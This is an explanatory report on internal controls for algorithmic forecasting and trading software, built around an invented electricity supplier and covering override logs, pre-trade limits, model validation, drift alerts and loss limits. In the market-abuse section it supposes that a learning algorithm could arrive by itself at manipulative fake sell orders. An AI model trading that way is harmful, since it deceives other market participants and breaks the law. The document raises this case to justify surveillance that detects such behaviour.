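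A useful log can be short. The software should automatically record the time, its own forecast and the replacement, so nobody can leave them out. The planner picks a reason from a list and adds the fact behind it, for example "bakery closed Tuesday, owner phoned". Once actual demand is known, a program calculates each forecast's error, and someone other than the planner reviews the results by reason and direction. The supplier should score next-day and next-month forecasts separately, because *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) identifies the time horizon and the uncertainty of the prediction as two critical influences on accuracy.

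The supplier could then adjust its traders' rights every six months. This invented log starts with a rule that allows changes of up to 10 MWh and requires a colleague's agreement for larger ones.

| Reason given | Overrides scored | Average gain per override | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reported a closure or reopening | 80 | +6 MWh | Up to 40 MWh without a colleague's agreement |
| Public event that the software does not know about | 9 | −2 MWh | No change until there are more cases |
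| "Forecast looks too low" | 140 | −3 MWh | Up to 5 MWh, and the software applies half |
| Correcting for yesterday's miss | 70 | −2 MWh | No longer a valid reason |

The small sample for public events matters because the most valuable overrides may be rare. A trader who correctly cuts the forecast before a one-off factory strike could save more in one evening than she loses on small overrides in a year. The supplier should therefore look at the total gain from overrides as well as the average, and wait for enough cases before it withdraws a right to override.

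Overrides are harder to score when they change the outcome. Customers use the same amount of electricity whatever their supplier forecasts, so the supplier can compare both the software's forecast and the override with actual demand. But a retailer that lowers a price or takes a product off the shelf never sees what would have sold otherwise. Zalando solved this by blocking some changes at random. A smaller firm could do the same with one in ten of its routine overrides, as long as it exempts urgent corrections, such as fixing a misplaced decimal point in a forecast.

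A trading desk can record the order its algorithm would have sent and compare it with later prices, but this only estimates the override's effect, because the firm cannot know whether the order would have found a seller. Override rights based on the log should cover only forecasts and ordinary orders. A trader's good record at predicting demand does not justify letting her raise a purchase limit, which exists in case she or the software is wrong.

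People may change their behaviour once they know their overrides are scored. A planner can give whichever reason has the best record, so the reviewer should occasionally check the stated fact, for instance by phoning the bakery. Planners may also stop making large changes if a single bad one brings criticism. The supplier can reduce this risk by judging each person's overrides over many months and never counting a decision to stop the software against anyone's score.

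## Which internal controls keep the software within its limits?

Besides override rights, which limit what people may change, firms use controls that limit what the software can do, including when nobody is watching it. Before any order exists, an investment firm lists its algorithms, restricts access to them and approves changes. Pre-trade controls then check each order. While the software trades, staff monitor it and the firm compares its own records with the exchange's. Afterwards, the firm carries out surveillance for market abuse and an internal audit.

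RTS 6 requires most of this chain. The European Commission explains in the preamble that different types of risk need different types of control. The invented supplier can follow the same design voluntarily.

### Inventory and owners

A firm cannot limit an algorithm it does not know it is running. The FCA therefore expects trading firms to keep a complete inventory of their algorithms. The best inventories it saw in 2025 described each algorithm's intended behaviour and named its owner, authorised operators and markets. Some also listed each algorithm's risk limits.

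The description of intended behaviour is easy to neglect. If the supplier's entry reads "buys the gap between forecast demand and earlier purchases, usually 40 to 80 MWh an evening", rather than just "power purchasing", a night-shift engineer can see that 4,500 MWh is a fault.

Firms also have to decide what counts as one entry. ESMA found that some might count trading across many instruments and exchanges as one strategy, while others might claim thousands. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a particular trading objective and produces distinguishable, testable trading behaviour. Under that definition, the supplier would list its evening purchasing algorithm separately from a program that sells surplus power.

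### Access and changes

Article 18 of RTS 6 requires a firm to know who has critical access to its systems, keep their number small and monitor what they do. The firm must also simulate cyber-attacks every year and promptly tell its regulator about any material security breach. Another article requires the firm to automatically block a trader's orders for any instrument the trader is not authorised to trade.

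At the supplier, a trader may need to change the price limit on an order but has no reason to edit the code that calculates quantities. An engineer needs to edit that code but should not approve his own edits.

RTS 6 requires firms to record the nature and date of each material change to their trading software, who made it and who approved it. Firms must also tell the traders in charge, the risk function and compliance staff about any change in what their systems do. Records help after a bad change but don't prevent one, so to avoid a case like Two Sigma's, a firm also needs software that blocks each change until a second person has approved it.

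ESMA's examples of material changes go well beyond rewriting the trading logic. At the supplier, they would include:

- using the existing algorithm on a second exchange
- cutting large orders into different slices
- loosening a limit or an alert
- replacing the company that supplies weather data
- retraining the forecasting model on newer data.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If the supplier's staff raise a safety margin in the demand forecast by 1% every month, after a year a 500 MWh forecast becomes about 563 MWh, and the supplier spends roughly €5,000 more on that evening hour. Comparing the current version with the last one the firm fully tested, and not just with last month's, would reveal the drift.

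Some firms in the FCA's review required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Others looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. The second approach takes less of a senior manager's time and also tests whether the firm's definition of a material change works.

### Five checks before an order leaves the firm

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five kinds of pre-trade control. ESMA expects a firm to apply all five to every instrument it trades algorithmically, or to justify any omission in its yearly self-assessment. It also expects firms not to rely solely on the exchange's controls. The limits below are invented.

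| Control | Limit at the supplier | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | No purchase above €120 per MWh | A price of €820 instead of €82 | 600 MWh instead of 60, at €82 |
| Maximum order volume | 50 MWh per order | 600 MWh instead of 60 | A hundred separate orders for 50 MWh |
| Maximum order value | €5,000 per order | 50 MWh at €110, which costs €5,500 but passes the first two limits | A huge order at a price near zero |
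| Maximum messages | 100 a minute | A loop that keeps placing and cancelling an order without trading | A loop that does this slowly |
| Throttle on repeated execution | 100 repeats, after which the software switches off | A loop that keeps buying 1 MWh | One order that is a hundred times too large |

The software needs a volume limit as well as a value limit because power can become very cheap on a windy night. At €1 per MWh, an order for 4,000 MWh costs only €4,000 and would pass the value limit, but it would leave the supplier with far more power than its customers could use. When prices are high, the value limit takes effect first.

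A price collar has to check both individual orders and orders over a period of time. If it only compared each bid with the latest price, it could miss an algorithm that pushes the market price up by raising its own bids €1 at a time.

The throttle limits the number of repeated orders but not their size. It stops the 1 MWh loop after 100 MWh, but a loop of 50 MWh orders could buy 5,000 MWh, for about €400,000, before reaching the same limit. RTS 6 therefore also requires market and credit limits based on, among other things, the firm's capital, strategy and risk tolerance. The firm must automatically block or cancel orders that could breach its own risk thresholds and, where appropriate, apply controls to each trader, desk, client and instrument as well as to the whole firm. The most useful limit for the supplier would be a cap on total purchases for each hour of delivery.

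Orders must count towards the limits as soon as the firm sends them. If the supplier counted only completed purchases, its algorithm could leave dozens of orders waiting at the exchange, and a sudden fall in the price could fill them all at once.

ESMA expects firms to calibrate the limits with quantitative data and to write down their reasoning. If the supplier's largest genuine order last year was 40 MWh, a limit of 50 MWh leaves some room but still blocks a 40 MWh order entered as 400. Firms should also count how often each limit blocks an order. People are tempted to raise a limit that blocks valid orders every week. If a limit blocked nothing all year, it may be too loose, or the software may have sent no faulty orders. The supplier can check by sending deliberately faulty orders in a test system, and ESMA expects firms to test their controls after any event that suggests a control may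 not be working.

### How the US Market Access Rule differs

One stated purpose of the US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), is to systematically limit a broker's financial exposure. A broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates.

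The rule does not list a message limit or a throttle. Its duplicate check can catch some of the faults those controls would catch, but the firm has to define a duplicate. A program splitting a large order may send a hundred identical small ones on purpose. Knight's router did this every day, so a check that looked only for identical orders would have either blocked its normal business or missed the fault.

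The rule is also broader than RTS 6 in one respect, because it covers orders that people enter by hand as well as those from algorithms. The controls must enforce some legal requirements before an order is sent, by blocking any order for a security that the broker or customer is not allowed to trade.

The rule lets brokers set their own thresholds, as long as they are appropriate. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* summarises the regulator's findings that some firms set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and failed to document why they considered them reasonable. For example, a control that blocks only orders above $1 billion does little to protect a broker that can afford to lose only $10 million.

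### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA's February 2026 briefing distinguishes pre-trade controls by who can bypass them. Firms covered by RTS 6 must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks.

For a control to count as a hard block, traders and trading desks must not be able to override it or evade it indirectly, for instance by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write the limits into the algorithm's code so that the algorithm cannot create an order that exceeds them.

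Trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the limits together, with support from IT. The traders know the market, the risk staff know how much the firm can afford to lose, and the compliance staff know the legal constraints. Any revision of the limits should involve risk and compliance staff. ESMA expects a thorough review of the limit before a trader can bypass a hard block, so a colleague's consent is not enough. This would rule out two traders informally approving each other's exceptions.

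A soft block uses the same criteria as a hard block, but with lower thresholds, and warns the trader before the order goes out. The supplier could set a soft block at 30 MWh and keep the hard block at 50 MWh. An order for 40 MWh would then trigger a warning, which the trader could override, while the hard block would stop an order for 60 MWh.

ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, having to retype the basket's value might have exposed the trader's mistake. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the monitoring staff, because a trader who overrides ten warnings in an hour may have stopped reading them.

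A firm may let traders set their own soft blocks if it trains them to do so. The warnings are then less independent of the traders but suit each trader's work, and the hard block still limits the damage if a trader sets the warning too high.

### Whole orders and their slices

A firm that checks only the small orders reaching the exchange can miss a large mistake. When the supplier's forecast jumps to 5,000 MWh, its algorithm calculates that it needs another 4,560 MWh and splits this into 456 orders of 10 MWh, each below the 50 MWh limit. The throttle would stop the algorithm only after 100 orders, when it had already bought 1,000 MWh.

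ESMA therefore expects firms to apply volume or value limits to both the original order (the parent) and its slices (the child orders). The supplier could cap parent orders at 150 MWh, which would block the 4,560 MWh order before slicing.

A limit on the parent order does not help if the slicing goes wrong. ESMA expects firms to keep a running total of the child orders and check it against the parent, a kind of check that Knight lacked. Suppose a normal 60 MWh parent is split into six 10 MWh slices, but a loop keeps sending more. The seventh slice would bring the total to 70 MWh, so the control would block it.

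### Sending an order that a control has blocked

Sometimes a control blocks a correct order. The supplier might sign a contract with a factory at noon and need 300 MWh that evening, twice the limit on a parent order. Article 15(6) of RTS 6 allows a firm to send such an order for a specific trade, on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

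At the supplier, the trader would explain the request, the risk officer would check the factory's contract and the resulting position, and the operations director would authorise that one purchase. The 150 MWh limit would stay in place for every other order. Raising the limit for the afternoon would be quicker, but it would also let through any faulty order that arrived in the meantime. Someone would also have to remember to lower it, and Citigroup left a raised threshold in place for two years.

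ESMA requires a thorough review before anyone overrides a hard block, which is a little difficult when this procedure may have to work within minutes. The procedure still meets the requirement if the risk function, when verifying, also checks whether the limit itself is still right. If the supplier needs an exception every week, the circumstances are no longer exceptional and it should recalibrate the limit.

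### Watching the trades and checking the records

A pre-trade control can only stop an order, but the trader and risk staff monitoring the algorithm can deal with what caused the order, for example by withdrawing the algorithm from one market. RTS 6 also requires an alert whenever an algorithm triggers an exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic interruption of trading after a sharp price move.

Some faults pass every pre-trade control. Suppose the supplier's algorithm tries to cancel a 10 MWh order just as a seller accepts it, and the exchange's confirmation of the trade gets lost. The algorithm records a cancellation and buys another 10 MWh. The new order has a normal size and price, so only a comparison with the exchange's records would reveal the extra 10 MWh.

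Article 17 of RTS 6 also requires an investment firm to be able to calculate its own exposure, and that of each trader and client, in real time. For derivatives, the firm must limit how much each strategy can own or owe in total. When one of these post-trade controls triggers a warning, the firm must act, for example by adjusting the algorithm or shutting it down.

### Surveillance for market abuse

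An algorithm can stay within every financial limit and still trade illegally. One form of manipulation is to place large sell orders with no intention of selling, wait for the price to fall, buy cheaply and then cancel the sell orders. An algorithm that learns from past trades could arrive at this pattern by itself, because it would have bought at lower prices after placing sell orders that it later cancelled.

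Article 13 of RTS 6 requires an automated surveillance system that covers all of a firm's orders and completed trades. If the system left out cancelled orders, the pattern above would look like a series of good purchases. The system must be able to replay past trading and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that next day if the process is partly manual. The firm has to review its filters at least once a year to reduce false alarms and missed cases. Staff pass suspicious cases to the compliance function, which decides whether to report them to the exchange or the regulator.

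REMIT's ban on manipulating energy markets covers the supplier's purchases instead, but the same data would work. A small supplier could start with one simple rule, such as listing every day its algorithm cancelled more than 90% of its sell orders while buying.

### Internal audit

Each year, an investment firm's risk management function writes a validation report on the firm's algorithms, governance and continuity plans. Under Article 9 of RTS 6, the internal audit function, if the firm has one, audits this report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The audit matters because the risk staff helped set the limits and so are partly judging their own work. ESMA expects the underlying self-assessment to state, for each article of RTS 6, whether the firm complies and why.

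An auditor can learn only what the firm believes about itself from its report, so she could also take ten recent changes from the software's own log and look for the approval of each. Starting from the approval file would not work, because unapproved changes are not recorded there.

### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA published a test of how firms apply these rules in August 2025. It covered ten large, medium and small firms that trade with their own money. The FCA first read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met firms about the points that needed closer examination. Its findings on most links in the chain were mixed:

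| Control | Sound | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Most firms had a complete one | Some did not specify who could operate each algorithm |
| Changes | Most firms had defined a material change clearly | Some had no documented definition, or gave the board no information on new deployments |
| Pre-trade and post-trade controls | All firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and many blocked orders on their own servers | Some had not defined who owned the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly |
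| Surveillance | Many firms had adapted their systems to the kind of trading they did | Some had invested too little, or left many alerts to a few people |
| Self-assessment | Quality had improved since a similar review in 2018 | Some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing and the training of compliance staff |

Automatic limits were the strongest controls, while many of the gaps concerned people and responsibilities. This pattern is plausible for firms that risk their own money, since they have a much stronger interest in blocking a ruinous order than in keeping a policy up to date. But a good limit can weaken over time if nobody is clearly responsible for checking that it still fits the market.

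The FCA reviewed a small sample of ten firms and worked mainly from documents, data and meetings. It does not report testing the firms' controls with faulty orders, so when it calls controls "adequate", it is judging their design more than measuring their performance.

### Forecasts that feed the accounts

A company that does no financial trading can ignore most of these rules, but its forecasts may come under internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep a company's published accounts reliable. Some forecasts enter the accounts, though the hypothetical supplier's forecast for a single evening does not, because the accounts record what the supplier actually paid for power.

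Suppose the supplier closes its books on 31 December but last read its customers' meters 20 days earlier. To record December's revenue, it has to estimate how much power they used since then. Its software estimates 160,000 MWh, worth €16 million at a selling price of €100 per MWh. If the estimate is 3% too high, the supplier reports €480,000 of revenue that it has not earned. A retailer has a similar problem when it forecasts how much of its stock it will have to sell below cost. Zillow's large write-down in 2021 also depended on a forecast, of the prices it expected to get for its houses.

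Auditors pay particular attention to such figures. *Audit Focus*, by staff of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, describes accounting estimates as often among the areas of greatest risk in an audit, and warns that auditors may anchor on management's number. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, one way to audit an estimate is to test the company's own process, including its methods, data and significant assumptions. The Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID-19 Environment* (2020) lists the length of the forecast period and the uncertainty of the trends among the factors for auditors to weigh. On those factors, an estimate of the last 20 days' consumption is fairly safe, but a forecast of power prices over the next three winters, which the supplier might need to decide whether its fixed-price contracts will lose money, would need more scrutiny.

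COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, wrote the framework that companies most commonly use to assess these controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) extends the framework to generative AI. The guidance is voluntary and does not cover every kind of AI, but COSO notes that the principles often apply to other kinds, so the supplier can also use them for a conventional forecasting model. COSO also advises companies to ask whether they need generative AI at all, since traditional machine learning is sometimes more reliable.

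Forecasting is one of the eight uses of AI for which COSO proposes specific controls. It recommends that qualified staff review any forecast that matters, and that the company compare forecasts with actual results and investigate large differences. COSO also recommends backtesting (running the model on past data) and challenger models (other models that forecast the same quantity). In one of its examples, a company retrains a model or returns to an earlier version when the error exceeds a set tolerance for two periods in a row. With a tolerance of 3%, the supplier would do this if its estimate missed by 4% in October and 5% in November, before it used the model for the year-end accounts.

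How much evidence the company must keep depends on whether it relies on the AI. COSO defines reliance as using the output as part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control works. If the supplier's accountant approves the €16 million after looking only at the software's number, she is relying on it. The supplier should then keep the model version and its configuration, explain how it chose the cases it checked, and keep enough records to show that the control worked. If she recalculates the figure from the grid operator's data and records the result, the supplier can keep less evidence about the model. Recalculating takes more of her time each month, but it works even if nobody can explain the model.

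In "The Vanishing Accrual", an illustrative case in the guidance, an accounting team used AI to record expected costs from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the software missed the change and left out the monthly cost, an error that a check of its arithmetic would not find. A month-end comparison revealed the gap because it did not depend on the software. The error delayed the closing of the books and led to a correction the next month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a regular review of the software's logic, and thresholds that trigger an investigation.

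Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* adds the percentage of overrides to the indicators companies should watch for signs of a failing model. The supplier already has this number if it keeps an override log. A rise from 5% to 20% in a month could mean that the forecasts have become worse or that a new planner trusts them less, and the reasons recorded in the log would help show which. Deloitte sells audits and advice on such controls, but this check costs almost nothing.

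### Do written controls bind in practice?

Some of the worst failures, including Knight's, happened at firms that had limits on paper. Knight's came less than two years after the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule. A yearly self-assessment may add to the problem by rewarding firms for describing controls well.

Supervisors' findings partly support this objection. After a flash crash (a sudden, steep fall in prices) in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025), most firms had the controls, but their implementation and governance often differed and were "not always robust".

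Supervisors reply that firms must show that the controls work. Hard blocks in the code do not depend on anyone remembering a policy, and the software itself provides evidence through its count of blocked orders. In the United States, firms test their controls periodically, and FINRA describes these tests as the basis for the chief executive's yearly certification. COSO similarly says that records should provide "traceability, not paperwork".

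The FCA also gave every firm in its review individual feedback and used attestations to make sure that some of them improved. An attestation is a formal assurance to the regulator, and whoever signs it is answerable if the promised repair is not made. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it used attestations with two of the ten firms and had made no further data requests by September 2025. That was only a month after the review, so the lack of requests is weak evidence about later supervision.

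This reply is convincing for limits that a program enforces and someone tests. It is weaker for duties that depend on judgement, such as a compliance officer's challenge to a trader, because a firm can document that a meeting took place even if nobody asked a difficult question.

Another criticism would apply even if every firm enforced every limit. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes rules on order limits, testing and self-assessment as often reductionist, because they rest on the assumption that a disorderly market can be traced directly to one firm's error. Suppose twenty electricity suppliers use similar software and receive the same forecast of a cold evening. Each buys an extra 50 MWh within its own limits, and together they push up the price for all of them. No supplier's internal controls would detect a fault. Exchanges can pause trading in such a case, and ESMA encourages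 firms to measure the effect of their own orders on the market during the day and adjust their limits. Neither step changes the suppliers' reliance on similar software and the same forecast.

In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) draw on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm. They apply the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that large accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and pass failures on quickly. They suggest that trading firms can reduce the risk of such accidents, though not remove it, by learning from high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with few accidents.

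Such organisations investigate near misses as if they were accidents. At the supplier, a hard block that stops a 600 MWh order has worked, and staff could simply correct the order and move on. In a near-miss review, they would ask why the software produced that order and whether any other program could do the same. After its smaller loss in 2011, Knight did not ask whether other programs could cause the same problem.

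## How does a firm judge the risk, and when are losses too large?

Order limits block purchases that are too large, but a poor forecast can also lose money through purchases of ordinary size. This is part of model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The hypothetical supplier's demand forecast could be accurate for homes and small businesses but lose money if someone applied it to a new factory customer.

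Banks have managed model risk formally for years, and other firms can copy their routine. Banks rank models by importance, have someone independent test the important ones, monitor them in use, and restrict or retire those that fail. Even a well-tested trading model may make no money, so a firm should also decide in advance how much the model may lose before it is stopped.

### US and UK guidance in late 2026

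On 17 April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their main 2011 guidance on model risk management with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes good practice but sets no requirements, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices.

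SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition covers the supplier's demand forecast but not the fixed rule that splits 60 MWh into six orders. A firm that ranked only its models could therefore overlook its order-splitting program, the kind of software that caused Knight's losses in 2012.

The guidance applies to conventional machine learning, but it also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to cover. In November 2026 one of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a separate framework for examiners who review banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The framework adds no requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework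 For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the OCC ties risk to a system's autonomy and the consequences of its actions, so a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks, building societies and certain large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. SS1/23 covers models "regardless of technology", so generative AI is not exempt. The PRA also asks firms to consider including complex rule-based programs that matter to the business, which would be a reason to include an order splitter. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) left the policy unchanged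 but clarified that firms do not have to meet these expectations before they receive that permission. They then have 12 months to do so.

Neither document applies to the supplier, but the PRA invites firms outside its scope to use the principles if they find them helpful.

### Ranking models by what they could cost

Under SR 26-2, a model's importance depends on how much money its output affects and what the firm uses it for. The PRA also wants firms to rate a model's complexity, which rises when the data is poor or the methods are hard to explain.

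Suppose the supplier now has an invented sideline. A second program forecasts how the price of power will move between the previous day's auction and delivery, and buys or sells to profit from the change. The supplier might rank three of its models like this:

| Model | What depends on it | How hard it is to judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening demand forecast | About €40,000 of power for each hour | Fairly easy, because actual demand soon becomes known | High |
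| Price forecast for the sideline | A profit or loss that could exceed €1 million a year | Hard, because luck can hide a lack of skill for years | High |
| Forecast of the supplier's own office use | About €50 of power a day | Easy | Low |

For a model like the last one, SR 26-2 suggests that listing it and watching for changes that would make it important may be enough. The supplier would have to rank the model again if it started using the office forecast for all its business customers.

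Ranking each model separately can hide a risk that several models share. Suppose the demand and price forecasts use the same weather feed, which misses a cold spell. The demand forecast leaves the supplier 60 MWh short on an evening when its trading sideline has also sold 100 MWh, expecting prices to fall. If the price rises by €100 per MWh, the supplier loses €16,000 because of one bad input. The PRA wants each firm to keep a single inventory of its models, partly to reveal such links.

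### Independent validation

Validation checks whether a model works as expected and where its limits lie. SR 26-2 says the people who challenge a model need the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the firm to get it changed. The PRA adds that validators should not help build the model or have a stake in its approval. Two Sigma lacked even a second approval for changes to its models.

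A small supplier may have only one person who understands its forecasting software. It could pay an outside specialist for a few days' work each year, or have its developer run the tests and someone independent review the results. The PRA accepts the second arrangement as one way to ensure impartiality, and SR 26-2 puts more weight on how rigorous the review is than on how the firm is organised.

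The validator at the supplier could start by rebuilding a week of forecasts from the raw data to expose errors in the code or the data feeds. She could then compare the software with a challenger model and look separately at the coldest evenings. If the data contain no evening below −8 °C, she should record that limit, because a forecast for −15 °C would extrapolate beyond the data. The PRA expects a firm's inventory to include such operating boundaries.

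If the supplier buys its model from a vendor, it may never see the code, but it can still compare the forecasts with its own customers' demand. It may also need to use a model before validation is complete, for example after its old software fails. SR 26-2 accepts this in urgent cases and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

### Why a good result on past data can mislead

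Backtesting overstates a strategy's quality most when its developer has tried many others. Suppose the sideline's developer tests 100 versions on five years of prices, and none has any skill. Each version's yearly profit averages zero in the long run, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results spread around their average) of €1 million. Some versions will make money over those five years by luck, and the developer will naturally pick the most profitable.

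| Worthless versions tried | Expected average yearly profit of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | €0 |
| 10 | €690,000 |
| 100 | €1.12 million |
| 1,000 | €1.45 million |

These figures assume that the versions' results are independent. Variations on one idea tend to make and lose money at the same times, which would reduce the effect but not eliminate it. The developer should therefore record every version he tries and keep some data aside for a single final test. If he revises the model after a poor final test, he needs new data for the next one.

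Hou and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 452 published patterns in share returns and found that most failed ordinary tests of statistical significance. But Chen and Zimmermann (2022) reproduced almost all of 319 published patterns. Zhu and Cai (2026), who discuss both studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, attribute the different results partly to different definitions, samples and thresholds, so published patterns are not all products of luck.

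A backtest can also use information the firm would not have had when it made the trading decision. If the supplier tests its demand forecast with recorded temperatures instead of the weather forecasts available at the time, the demand forecast will look more accurate than it could have been. Corrected meter readings cause the same problem if they arrived weeks after the decision. Zhu and Cai cite a case in which removing this kind of information eliminated the excess return of a well-known machine-learning strategy.

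Language models add a less visible leak, because their training data may include the events they are tested on. If a model is asked to "forecast" power prices for the summer of 2022, its training data may already show that gas prices soared that year. The supplier should test such a model only on events after its training data end, which leaves much less history to test on.

Trading costs can also erase a profit shown in a backtest. If the sideline earned €1 million in a backtest by trading 500,000 MWh, it made €2 per MWh. A backtest usually assumes that the program's orders do not move the price. If they move it by €1 per MWh against the supplier, the supplier loses half the profit.

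Zhu and Cai conclude that the public research up to August 2026 does not show any general AI method earning lasting profits after costs, across different market conditions and at scale. Some firms may have succeeded privately, since a firm with a profitable method has good reason not to publish it. But without such public evidence, the supplier should not take a vendor's backtest as proof.

Live trading gives better evidence, but slowly. If the sideline's true average profit is €1 million a year, with a standard deviation of €1 million, the observed average would take about four years to reach twice its standard error. Few firms would wait that long before trading at full scale, so most have to start while they are still unsure whether the sideline is profitable.

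### From the test system to the live market

RTS 6 focuses more on whether an algorithm behaves properly in the market than on whether it makes money. Article 5 requires an investment firm to have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm does nothing unintended, obeys RTS 6 and the exchange's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must also be able to switch it off if necessary. According to the preamble, the testing requirements do not cover programs that only make investment decisions, as long as people carry out the resulting orders manually.

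Article 6 requires a conformance test, which checks that the algorithm and the exchange's system interpret each other's data correctly. A firm must run one when it joins an exchange, when the exchange materially changes its system, and before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm. For example, if an exchange started quoting power in quarter-hours instead of hours, the test should reveal whether the supplier's software would buy four times too much.

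Most other tests must take place in an environment separate from the live system (Article 7). The firm may use an exchange's or vendor's test system but remains responsible for the testing. In the FCA's 2025 review, firms that used third-party algorithms relied on their vendor's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how those algorithms were developed. The better firms tested on periods of market stress and added new periods of stress to their tests soon after they happened. For the supplier, this would mean testing on the most volatile winter evenings rather than an average month.

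Article 8 requires a firm to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of exchanges. The supplier could start its sideline on one exchange with a single evening hour and cap its position at 10 MWh. The Commission wants this caution even for an algorithm that already works well elsewhere, because an exchange with fewer buyers and sellers may react differently to the same orders.

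The yearly self-assessment under Article 9 includes two stress tests, one on messages and one on trading volume. Under Article 10, the second runs at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. ESMA accepts a reasonable level of assurance for this test, which it considers harder because it has to cover everything from creating an order to processing the completed trade. If the supplier's busiest day in that period had 400 trades, it would test 800 and check that its position records kept up. But after a quiet summer, twice the recent peak may be less than a normal day in a cold January, so a cautious firm would also test against its busiest day on record.

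Article 11 requires a deeper review for a larger material change. But if a supplier retrains its forecasting model every Sunday, each update may be too small to trigger any review, so the small recalibrations ESMA warns about can add up.

The PRA asks banks to compare a model's outputs before and after a material change with actual outcomes, including when the change builds up as the model recalibrates itself. The supplier could do this by running a frozen copy of the last version it fully tested alongside the live one. A gap of more than 2% between their outputs would trigger a new test, even if each recalibration made only a small difference.

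### Noticing that a forecast has drifted

A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. If many of the supplier's customers install heat pumps, evening demand will rise, and a model trained on last year's data will forecast too little demand. A firm that checks only for very large misses will be slow to notice.

Suppose the forecast's errors used to average zero with a standard deviation of 10 MWh, and demand now averages 10 MWh above the forecast. Under one possible rule, the program sends an alert when the forecast misses by more than 30 MWh on a single evening. Another rule, called a CUSUM chart, uses a running total. Every evening the program adds the amount by which demand exceeded the forecast, minus 5 MWh, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It keeps a second total for errors in the other direction and sends an alert when either total exceeds 50 MWh.

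| Rule | Average time to notice the heat pumps | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single miss above 30 MWh | 44 evenings | 370 evenings |
| Running total above 50 MWh | 10 evenings | 465 evenings |

The running total is much faster because it adds up small errors in the same direction. The figures are calculated for errors that are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve). Real errors often come in groups, for instance when a wrong weather forecast affects three days in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent. The supplier should set the threshold by running the rule on its own past errors.

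After an alert, comparing the main model with the challenger model can help find the cause. If both have become less accurate, demand has probably become harder to predict. If only the main model has, the problem is more likely its data or its method. The supplier can also monitor the inputs and send an alert when, for example, the temperature falls below anything in the training data. This alert can arrive before the forecast has missed.

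People often respond to drift by adding a correction, such as an extra 10 MWh each evening for the heat pumps. The PRA accepts such adjustments but expects firms to report results with and without them, and to consider whether a recurring correction points to a flaw in the model. If the supplier still needs the extra 10 MWh after three months, it should retrain or rebuild the model.

When a model performs much worse than expected, the PRA suggests allowing it only under strict controls, or banning it for certain purposes. The supplier could keep using a weak price forecast for market summaries but stop trading on it. The supplier should keep a retired model in its inventory and record why it was retired, because the model may be useful as a challenger. But it should remove the model's code from its live servers, unlike Knight, which left Power Peg on its servers for nine years after it stopped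 using it.

### Choosing a loss limit

Suppose the sideline works and earns an average of €1 million a year after trading and running costs, with a standard deviation of €1 million. It will still lose money in about one year in six. The supplier needs a loss limit that a working strategy will rarely reach but a broken one will reach quickly.

If a strategy earns μ a year on average with a standard deviation of σ, and trades indefinitely, the chance that its total profit ever falls L below the starting point is:

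exp(−2μL / σ²)

If μ and σ are both €1 million and L is in millions of euros, this becomes exp(−2L). The chance shrinks exponentially as L grows because a strategy must lose €1 million before it can lose €2 million. Once it has, it is as likely to lose another million as it was to lose the first, so the two probabilities multiply.

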